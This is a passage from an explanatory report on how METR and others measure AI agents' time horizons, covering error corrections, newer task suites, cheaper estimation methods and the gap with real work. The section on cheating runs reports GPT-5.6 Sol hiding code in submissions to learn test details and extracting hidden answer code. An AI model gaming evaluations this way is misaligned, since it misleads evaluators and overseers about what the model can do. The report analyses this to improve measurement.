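Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose as the errors grew, and extended this relationship backward to estimate the horizons without any errors. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

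The effect of errors in human times is very uncertain, because nobody can remove the real errors to measure it. When Barry added about as much error as he thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. He thinks correcting these errors might lower the best AIs' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

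The effects of the correction and the choice of curve overlap. With the shared-steepness curve, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Before the correction, METR's curve gave a horizon more than three and a half hours longer than the shared-steepness curve did, but after it the two differ by 13 minutes. Adding up the separate effects would therefore exaggerate how far the true horizon might be below the published one.

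ErnestScribbler found a smaller effect from random errors. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Errors in one direction mattered more, as did counting failed human attempts, which Barry did not do. Barry's correction lowers the best AIs' horizons and ErnestScribbler's raises them, so the direction of the total error is unclear.

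### Runs in which the AI cheats

Reviewers also have to decide how to score an AI that passes a task by cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this decision mattered more than any other choice in the analysis. In June, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for this model than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

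The same set of runs gave three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

The top of the second interval is nearly six years of full-time work.

A few long tasks are enough to produce differences of this size. For example, suppose an AI again solves 18 of 20 2.5-hour tasks. Of five 20-hour tasks, it solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. If the cheating counts as failure, the AI has solved two of five and its horizon is about 14 hours. If METR leaves out the two tasks it cheated on, the AI has solved two of three and its horizon is 52 hours. If the cheating counts as success, the AI has solved four of five, and the fitted curve is so flat that it doesn't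 fall to 50% until about 700 hours.

Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheats has a problem. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the model achieved by legitimate means, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes can credit the model with two weeks of programming when it only found the answer in a badly hidden file. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly when the honest solution is hard, the remaining tasks are easier than is typical for their length, and the estimated time horizon is too long.

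METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range its suite can measure, and the middle one lacks data from several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest follows the usual rules, but it depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same tasks and model could get different horizons if they word their instructions differently.

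More tasks wouldn't solve this problem if the model cheated on the same proportion of them. METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or models that cheat less.

METR judged the model's ability from its scores on other benchmarks and from the long-term trend, which suggested that it was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. If the model was not far ahead, 270 hours is much too high, but this evidence is too imprecise to show whether the right figure is 11 hours or, say, 30.

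### Training on similar tasks

A company can also raise its model's measured horizon even if the model doesn't cheat, because the topics of METR's tasks are public. *How to game the METR plot* observes that most tasks in the range that mattered in 2025 were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. Training on similar exercises might help a model solve only one or two more tasks, but that would be enough to raise its horizon noticeably.

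The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down to a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved more than half the tasks just above that length. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because such skills can be dangerous. If so, Anthropic's safety policy lowered the model's horizon, and training on a few dozen contests could have raised it.

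This shows that the suite is easy to target, but there is little evidence that anyone has targeted it. OpenAI says that it works on these kinds of skills for its Codex programming models, but the post doesn't accuse companies of training to improve their place on METR's chart. Companies have good commercial reasons to make models better at programming. If the training really makes a model better at cybersecurity, its longer horizon is accurate for cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that the model has improved equally at work it wasn't trained for.

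If models had memorized METR's public tasks, their horizons should fall when METR leaves those tasks out and uses only the private ones. When METR did this, the 50% horizons changed little, except for Opus 4.6's, and some rose. According to Barry, the 80% horizons changed more and were somewhat lower for many recent models.

These results count against widespread memorization, but they can't rule out training on similar tasks. Such training would improve a model's results on both groups, so the comparison would show no difference.

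The large drop for Opus 4.6 is also hard to interpret. Its success on the RE-Bench problems seems to reflect a real skill, whether or not Anthropic trained for it, because the model also does well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. If METR had used only private tasks and corrected for errors in human times, its standard curve would have put Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and close to the bottom of the published confidence interval.

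A better test would be to write new tasks on subjects that METR had never announced, match them in length to the old ones, and compare the results. Until someone does this, the size of the effect will remain unknown.

### The size of each effect

The changes below are relative to METR's standard result, except those in the first row, which are relative to the result before the correction. For comparison, the choice of tasks often changes the result by about a factor of two in either direction.

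| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the regularization penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Allowing difficulty to rise unevenly | Large for some horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, very small for the strongest AIs | Very small for the strongest AIs |
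| Correcting random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best AIs (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models | Smaller |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | – |
| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5% to 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly lower for recent models |
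| Dropping the SWAA tasks, or the weighting by family | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | – |
| Training on similar tasks | Not measured | Not measured |

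## What have newer and longer test suites shown?

Kinniment and colleagues introduced METR's TH2 on November 20, 2026, because TH1.1 was nearly saturated. TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

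The report covers only public models and focuses on skills that matter for AI research and development, because METR wants to know whether AI could speed up AI development. This question is narrower than how good AI is at long tasks in general.

### The trend on longer tasks

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best horizon across TH1.1 and TH2 doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is tenfold growth in a year. TH1.1's doubling times were 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, equivalent to seventeenfold and sevenfold yearly growth. The new figure lies between the two, so it gives no sign that progress stalls once tasks get longer.

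A trend that runs across two suites is less certain than one from a single suite, because a change of tasks can look like a change in ability. METR had this problem when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new suite. The rest had been withdrawn, needed a very different scaffold, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

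GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with that change of suites. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon takes a little over two months to grow that much. If TH2's tasks are easier for AI than TH1.1's tasks of the same length, models measured on TH2 will seem to have made a similar jump. The best way to guard against this error is to run the same models on both suites.

Kinniment and colleagues also report weaker results on more expensive tasks. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in cost, so a horizon may depend partly on how many expensive tasks the suite contains.

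### Tasks that require judgment

METR also tested AIs on two kinds of work that a program can't easily score. In one, AIs designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, AIs scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Task length doesn't easily explain the second result. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or perhaps an hour, while the best AIs of 2026 solve many programming tasks that take people a working day or more. A long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't guarantee success at much shorter work of another kind.

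One likely reason is that companies train their models on work that a program can score. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks have the same bias, because a test that a program can score tends to contain clear-cut work. He compares benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AIs reliably complete only much shorter tasks. He credits METR with trying to close the gap.

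The models do seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful. Both results can hold if meeting the bar requires only a competent design, while a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run.

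Neither result shows how fast the models are improving. METR can count the doublings between a two-hour horizon and an eight-hour one, but nobody knows how large the gap is between "clearly below" and "borderline above", or whether the next step up is equally large. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A count of useful designs would be easier to interpret than a grade, but it would need many designs. If METR's staff judged 20 and found none useful, the AI's true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Each extra design takes a researcher's time, and someone at another organization might disagree about which ones are useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thinks a fuller understanding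 will take much more work.

### Testing a model before its release

Limited time is another obstacle. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it that September. It used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

Ten business days is a short time to test an AI on long tasks. Suppose a task takes a person 500 hours, or about three months, and an AI works five times as fast. One attempt would take the AI 100 hours, or more than four days without pausing. METR could run many attempts at once, but if they revealed a fault in the task, METR would have time to fix it and start again only once or twice.

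One of the five tasks was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tasks like this are slower to saturate than pass-or-fail tasks because a faster method may always exist, so there is no full score to reach. But the speed of a training run doesn't translate into hours of human work, and skill at this one problem may not carry over to others.

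Another task used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Those ratings provide the standard, so METR doesn't need to know how long the rating took.

METR did this work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it wasn't meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policies.

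### Long in steps or long in hours

Many researchers who write about long tasks don't measure length in human time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. It classifies METR's time horizon separately, as a property of the AI rather than of the task.

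A task can be long by one definition and short by the other. Copying 300 addresses into a form takes at least 300 actions but perhaps only three hours. Finding the flaw in a mathematical proof could take a week but end in a one-line correction. Peng and colleagues list further meanings of "long", including the number of stages that can be checked separately, how long the AI runs and how much text it has already produced. They point out that a single command can change hundreds of files, while an AI that keeps retrying can produce a long record on a short task.

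A benchmark described as long-horizon may give no indication of how long its tasks take people. Converting steps into hours would require timing people on the tasks.

Chen and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The same model completes longer tasks when it has better software for storing notes, recovering from errors and dividing up work, so a rise in scores on a long test may be partly due to better scaffolding.

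One person sorted the survey's papers, mostly by automatic rules, and by the survey's own estimate about one in 20 is misclassified. The survey also underrepresents tests published only in blog posts or technical reports, as METR's TH1.1 and TH2 were.

### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses a simulated computer network that an AI has to break into and move through in 32 steps. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours, which puts it among the longer tasks in TH1.1, but the average step would take only about 38 minutes.

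Counting steps makes it possible to compare AIs that never finish. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard, the AI's chance of success at each is independent of the others, and an attempt ends at the first failure:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

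The AIs in the top two rows would probably both fail to complete the attack in ten attempts. A test that recorded only success or failure would rate them as equal, even though one gets about twice as far as the other.

However, real steps vary in difficulty. If the ninth step requires a technique that an AI doesn't know, the AI will stop after eight steps every time, even if it could have done the remaining 23. Completing 16 steps also doesn't necessarily amount to ten hours of human work, because the early steps may be quicker.

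The network is also a single task. If the correlation between runs is 0.7, as assumed earlier, ten attempts at it give about as much information as 1.4 independent tasks. The institute can learn a lot about how an AI handles this attack, but much less about how it would do on other 20-hour tasks, even within cybersecurity.

Chen and colleagues find the same shift toward scoring intermediate steps across the research they survey, because a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. They warn that developers increasingly reward models for intermediate steps during training too, and that if trainers and testers share the same mistaken idea of progress, a model can learn to appear to advance without getting closer to the goal.

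### Long programming projects

MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR, avoids the difficulty of scoring large projects by having AIs rebuild existing programs. The AI can run the original but can't see its source code. The tester gives both versions the same inputs and compares the outputs. To make a task longer, the tester only has to choose a larger program, and the AI can organize its code in any way.

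The human times are estimates, as they are for most of METR's own long tasks. Copying a program also removes much of the difficulty of a real project, because the programmer can run the original to answer questions. Someone adding currencies to an online shop has to find out what the owner wants. Success on MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that an AI can carry out a large, well-specified job, but weak evidence that it can work out what the job should be.

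SWE-Milestone is closer to ordinary programming in one respect, because an AI has to build on code it wrote earlier. This can lower scores sharply. Peng and colleagues report that on scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, one AI system scored 93.2% when it began each step from correct code and 21.1% when it worked continuously. But SWE-Milestone measures the length of the work in development steps, so these scores can't be placed on METR's scale.

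The tests give up different things in exchange for length:

| Test | Length | Basis for the length | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH2's longer tasks | Far longer than the original suite's | Estimated human time | Room to measure stronger AIs | Certainty about the hours |
| METR's judgment tasks | Not given in hours | – | Closer to the choices researchers make | A scale that shows the rate of progress |
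| Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | No fixed end point | – | No full score to reach | Variety |
| UK institute's network | 20 hours, 32 steps | Estimated human time | Credit for partial progress | Variety |
| MirrorCode | Grows with the program copied | Estimated human time | Large projects that a program can score | Unclear goals |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 steps in seven projects | Number of steps | AIs must build on their own work | Comparison with human time |

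Of these, only TH2 extends METR's scale to longer tasks, so it is the most useful for following the trend. For deciding whether to give an AI a particular two-week project, a narrower test that resembles the project may be more informative.

### The price of leaving room for progress

Test designers want long tasks that AIs rarely complete, so that the test will last. But low success rates are hard to measure precisely. A formula that Peng and colleagues use for planning tests shows how hard. If an AI succeeds at a rate P in m independent attempts, the variance of the logarithm of its measured success rate is roughly

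(1 − P) / (m × P)

The square root of this variance is the typical error in the logarithm of the success rate, which means the rate itself is off by some factor. An AI that succeeds half the time and makes ten attempts has a variance of 0.1, so its measured rate is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. For an AI that succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts give a variance of 0.9 and a typical error of a factor of about 2.6. It would need 90 attempts to bring that factor down to 1.4.

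If each attempt is at a different 80-hour task, 90 attempts require three times as many tasks as the hypothetical $2.28 million budget paid for. A suite of very long tasks therefore gives its least precise results when it is new and AIs fail almost every task. The results become more precise as AIs improve, then less precise again when the suite is nearly saturated.

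## Can ability on long tasks be estimated without timing people?

To place an AI's result on METR's scale, researchers need to know whether the AI completed the task and how long the task takes a person. The hypothetical budget of $2.28 million covered only the cost of timing people. Some cheaper methods estimate the human time instead of measuring it, but still have an AI attempt the long task. Others also skip the AI's attempt, which saves more money but leaves no result to check.

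### Asking an expert

For most of TH1.1's long tasks, METR uses either an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed when checking the task. Some of the estimates METR could later check were off by more than a factor of four.

An expert estimating how long a task takes may overlook the time spent on approaches that fail. METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors to the public NanoGPT speedrun about six of their improvements. They remembered spending 5 to 40 hours on each, 142 hours in total, and most of that time went into failed ideas. One 25-hour improvement began with about 20 hours of exploration, and the idea that worked took very little time to implement.

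METR then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours from the code changes and the contributors' written discussion. The prompt included a warning that a small change can take weeks of work, but the model's total was still 37% below the contributors' total. It estimated about 7 hours for an improvement that its contributor put at 40, much of it spent reading and experimenting.

METR corrected for this by multiplying the model's estimates by 1.58. It had only six improvements to compare, so the 95% interval for that factor is wide, from 1.07 to 2.62. If the same correction applied to a task estimated at 80 hours, the task would take about 126 hours, with a plausible range of 86 to 210.

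Other AI models make different mistakes. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate from task descriptions how long tasks would take people. On cybersecurity contests, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated the hours. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together and barely distinguished the longer bugs from one another. A single correction factor therefore couldn't fix such estimates for a suite of long tasks.

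An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong person is doing the task. METR's human times are for newcomers, so an expert who estimates how long the task would take them in code they know will give too short a time, even if they are right about themselves.

### Using records of past projects

Records have the advantage that someone did the work. Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity contest problems, lists how long the first team took to solve each one, from under five minutes to over 24 hours. But a first-solve time is the fastest among all the teams that tried, so it will usually be shorter than METR's average of the times of several successful people.

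Another problem is that the speedrun record shows only ideas that worked, as METR (2026) points out in an earlier note. Interviews can recover some of the missing hours, but someone has to decide which hours count. One contributor estimated that his background thinking and conversations took about 500 hours over a year, though the main text of METR's post mentions only "several days". Spread over his 18 improvements, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six improvements took on average.

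The recorded time also depends on what other people had already done. By the AI model's estimates, a contributor who borrowed an existing technique needed about two hours for each 1% of extra speed, and one who invented something needed about eight times as long. The borrowed technique didn't necessarily take less work to develop, since its inventor may have spent months on it.

Many benchmarks come with rough ratings of how long their tasks take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used such ratings to estimate horizons on nine benchmarks without new experiments. Many of those horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in their benchmark. Ratings also often stop being informative where long tasks begin. For example, the top category in SWE-bench Verified is "more than four hours", which could mean five hours or fifty.

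Estimates and records of task length can be wrong, but researchers who use them still observe the AI attempting the actual task. If an AI completes a project that experts estimate would take a person 80 hours, and the true figure is 40 or 160, the researchers are wrong about the length by a factor of two, but they have still seen the AI complete a long task.

### Predicting human time from AI results

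METR uses human times to predict which tasks an AI will complete. BRIDGE reverses this and uses AIs' successes and failures to predict human times. Its developers, most of them at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, proceed as follows:

1. They collect the results of many AIs on many tasks. The tasks include the 170 in METR's TH1, software faults, machine learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity contests. About half of the possible pairs of AI and task have a result.
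2. They give each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain the results. The log-odds of success are a × (ability − difficulty), where a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. This step uses no human times.
3. They take METR's tasks, whose human times they know, and fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time.
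4. They use the line to convert the difficulty of any other task into a human time.

An AI's 50% horizon is the human time of a task whose difficulty equals the AI's ability.

On METR's tasks, the line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 11.5 hours.

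Liu and colleagues checked the predictions on tasks they had not used to fit the line. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded first-solve time, although the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in those times. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the engineers' ratings. Both sets of predictions were better than the AI models' direct guesses.

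The Cybench check leaves out every problem that no AI solved, because BRIDGE can't reliably estimate their difficulty. Suppose one project takes a person 20 hours and another takes 200. If the same AIs attempt both and all fail, the projects have identical records, so BRIDGE can't estimate different lengths for them. This happens most often with the longest tasks.

There is also little evidence for the line at the long end. The results on METR's tasks come from fourteen AIs, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. These AIs probably failed most of the tasks longer than eight hours, so their results don't help much in estimating how much harder a 30-hour task is than a 10-hour one.

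Liu and colleagues nevertheless predict that most medal-winning results in machine learning competitions take people between 4 and 64 hours, and that a valid entry takes much less. It makes sense that a medal takes longer, but no measured human times confirm the predicted hours.

The conversion may also change above 30 hours, as it does in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. By BRIDGE's line, a task two units harder than a 30-hour one takes 153 hours, or about four working weeks. If each unit instead multiplied human time by five in that range, the AIs' results would be the same, but the task would take 750 hours, or four and a half months.

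BRIDGE and METR already disagree at five hours. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first and puts the best model's horizon at roughly two hours, whereas METR measured about five hours for Opus 4.5. The different mix of tests could explain some of the gap. BRIDGE's horizons double about every six months, close to METR's seven, and Liu and colleagues regard this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because BRIDGE's hours come from METR's tasks and the theoretical argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

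BRIDGE can also underestimate how long tasks take if the grading is lenient. Its most common predictions for GDPval, a set of office tasks designed by experienced professionals, are between 4 and 15 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro graded the AIs' work on these tasks without seeing any expert's answer. If it passed poor work, the tasks would look easier than they are, which would shorten the predicted times.

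In some kinds of work, there may be no useful relation between human time and AI success to calibrate. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time is only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant work.

### Converting a general score into a horizon

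The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that Epoch AI calculates from an AI's results on many benchmarks. The calculation estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the known scores, so AIs can be compared even if they took different tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index and a way to convert its scores into time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AIs that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. With C as the ability on the paper's own scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the result is

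50% horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 minutes, while METR's figure is about an hour. Ability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Single benchmarks usually do worse, and SWE-bench Verified did not help predict horizons at all, even though it tests programming.

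However, AIs with the same overall score can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on programming than their overall scores implied, and worse on a test that involves images. An AI that is unusually good at programming would have a longer horizon on METR's tasks than the formula predicts.

The formula can produce a horizon of any length. Ho and colleagues extend the trend in abilities to October 2028, when they expect a score of about 4.4. They estimate a horizon of 17 weeks at that point, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, so these are presumably calendar weeks of 168 hours. Those 1,900 hours are nearly a year of working time and more than 800 times the horizon METR had measured for GPT-5.

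Naam describes a similar rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Among the AIs METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five points on Epoch's published index. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, so by this rule an AI that scored 15 points higher would have an 80% horizon of about 32 hours.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, used this kind of conversion to estimate that the strongest AIs available in late 2026 can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. He started from Anthropic's internal capability index, so his estimate also depends on how well that index tracks METR's horizons. The figure is presumably for 50% success, since Naam's conversions for 80% success are only about six hours for Google's AI and nine for OpenAI's.

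Todd arrived at this figure by converting AIs' higher scores on other tests into hours, using a relation observed in older AIs with shorter horizons. No AI had to attempt a 30-hour task. If an AI improved at short exam questions but still failed every 30-hour project, its score and its converted horizon would both rise.

The result is also sensitive to how many points it takes to double the horizon. In the example of an AI 15 points above Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon would be 54 hours if a doubling took four points and 23 hours if it took six.

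The best argument for converting index scores into time horizons is that the two measures have changed together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and describes this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. But if each doubling of the horizon always took the same number of index points, both should have accelerated by the same percentage. Both estimates are uncertain, so the mismatch doesn't disprove that rule, but the evidence is a weak basis for extending the rule to tasks of a week or more.

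### Comparing what AI and people achieve for the same money

METR's expenditure horizon measures ability by budget instead of task length. It is the budget at which an AI and people would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Suppose people need $2,500 to make a program 1% faster, while an AI does so with $1,000 but makes no further improvement with more money. With $1,000, the AI is ahead, because people would have made the program only 0.4% faster. With $2,500, both achieve 1%, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500, and people do better with a larger budget.

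Researchers can use this method without observing anyone complete a two-week task, because they only need to know how much people usually gain from another hour of work. The method also counts every small gain by the AI, so one run gives more information than a pass-or-fail result would.

METR tried this approach on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates, after the correction of 1.58, imply about 1,650 hours of human work in total, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Since January 2025, each 1% gain in speed has taken about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. The two contributors' own figures come to about 14 hours.

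Six AI systems then started from the 78th improvement. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 graphics processors. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

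These figures depend heavily on what human improvements cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking is roughly the same in all three cases, though GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first. A fourfold error in the human cost can change the horizon fourfold or more, so this method, like the others, needs good records of human work.

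At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. This is not Opus 4.8's time horizon, because a time horizon ignores what the AI costs to run, while here the AI had to match people at the same price. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on them. But a cheaper setup probably wouldn't have changed the horizons much, because the AIs soon stopped finding large gains.

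METR's explanation is that AIs quickly find certain kinds of improvement but can't find others, so running the AI again doesn't double the gain. Much of what the AIs tried was small adjustments to settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too narrowly fitted to the test. Opus 4.8's acceptable changes produced a gain of about 0.9%, which would have cost about $2,250 in human labor.

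Some features of the trial may have made the AIs look worse than they are. An AI made at least one of the earlier improvements, so AIs may already have found some of the easier gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR tested none of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also notes that the trial measures AIs working alone, although researchers usually work with them.

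Other runs were biased in the opposite direction. When METR started AIs from the 12th improvement, the AIs used ideas from later improvements that they seemed to remember from training, so METR discarded those runs. It found no sign that AIs started from the 78th improvement remembered later ones.

The method suits problems with a clear score and steady progress. It would be of little use for the online shop's currency project, where the first 60 hours of work might produce nothing a customer can use. It also stops working if AIs become cheaper than people at every budget, because the two curves then never cross.

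The whole speedrun is a 1,650-hour project, but the average improvement took people only about 20 hours. The trial therefore shows how far AIs can extend a long project before they stall, not whether they can complete one from the beginning.

### Which methods add evidence about long tasks

Researchers learn something new about long tasks only when an AI attempts one. When a task's length comes from an expert's estimate or a record of past work, researchers still see whether the AI succeeds, and only the length is uncertain. The NanoGPT trial also adds evidence, because the AIs worked for up to five days on a problem with a record of people's progress. BRIDGE can add some evidence if a few AIs solve the long tasks and others fail, but its hours still come from extending METR's line. Converting a capability score into hours adds no evidence, so Todd's 30 to 40 hours is a forecast of what a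 longer test would find.

Estimates would be more useful if someone checked a few of them against measured times. METR could have experts estimate the length of all 30 invented 80-hour tasks, then time people on five chosen at random. Three successful attempts at each of the five would cost $120,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses and failed attempts. Five tasks would give only a rough correction to the estimates for the other 25, but the correction would come from tasks of the right length.

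## What do the results say about real work that lasts days or months?

Completing half of METR's 16-hour tasks suggests that an AI is close to handling a month-long project at a company only if two assumptions hold. The first is that success on tests carries over to real work of the same length, and the second is that horizons keep growing until they reach months. OpenAI and Google have published data relevant to the first assumption. No comparable data exist for the second, so forecasters extend the trend.

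### Messier tasks and stricter graders

To look for a gap between tests and real work, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that make real work messy and scored every task in METR's suite that takes people a minute or longer on them. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half. He sees a strong case for treating this as METR's main result, because those tasks come closest to what software engineers do.

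We can't tell from the 30% figure how much messiness hurts performance, because the messier tasks may also have been longer. The figure also covers only models from 2025 and earlier. But it may overstate how well models would do on real work, because a program scored even the messiest tasks and none of them involved other people.

METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, but defends the trend by pointing to the similar growth it found in other fields. This defense holds if messiness reduces AIs' success by about the same amount at every task length. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of success by 1. With b at 0.6, an AI with a four-hour horizon on clean tasks would have a horizon of about an hour and a quarter on messy ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AIs would reach four hours on messy tasks six months later than on clean ones. A forecast based on clean tasks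 would then be six months too early for messy work but otherwise right. However, goals have more time to change during a month-long project than during a one-hour task, so the effect of messiness may well grow with length.

The choice of grader can matter even more. In follow-up work, METR found that AIs score substantially lower when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on a program. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

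If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, they would accept only 45% of the work of an AI that passed the tests 90% of the time. Its success rate could never exceed 50%, even on trivial tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because maintainers send back people's code too, and an AI could fix many of the faults once someone explained them. But explaining them takes someone's time, which a horizon based on automatic tests doesn't count.

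### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI can observe real work directly, because its researchers give tasks to AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company measures the results:

- The tasks are whatever members of the research organization ask coding agents to do. This includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.
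- OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a human would take. It doesn't time anyone.
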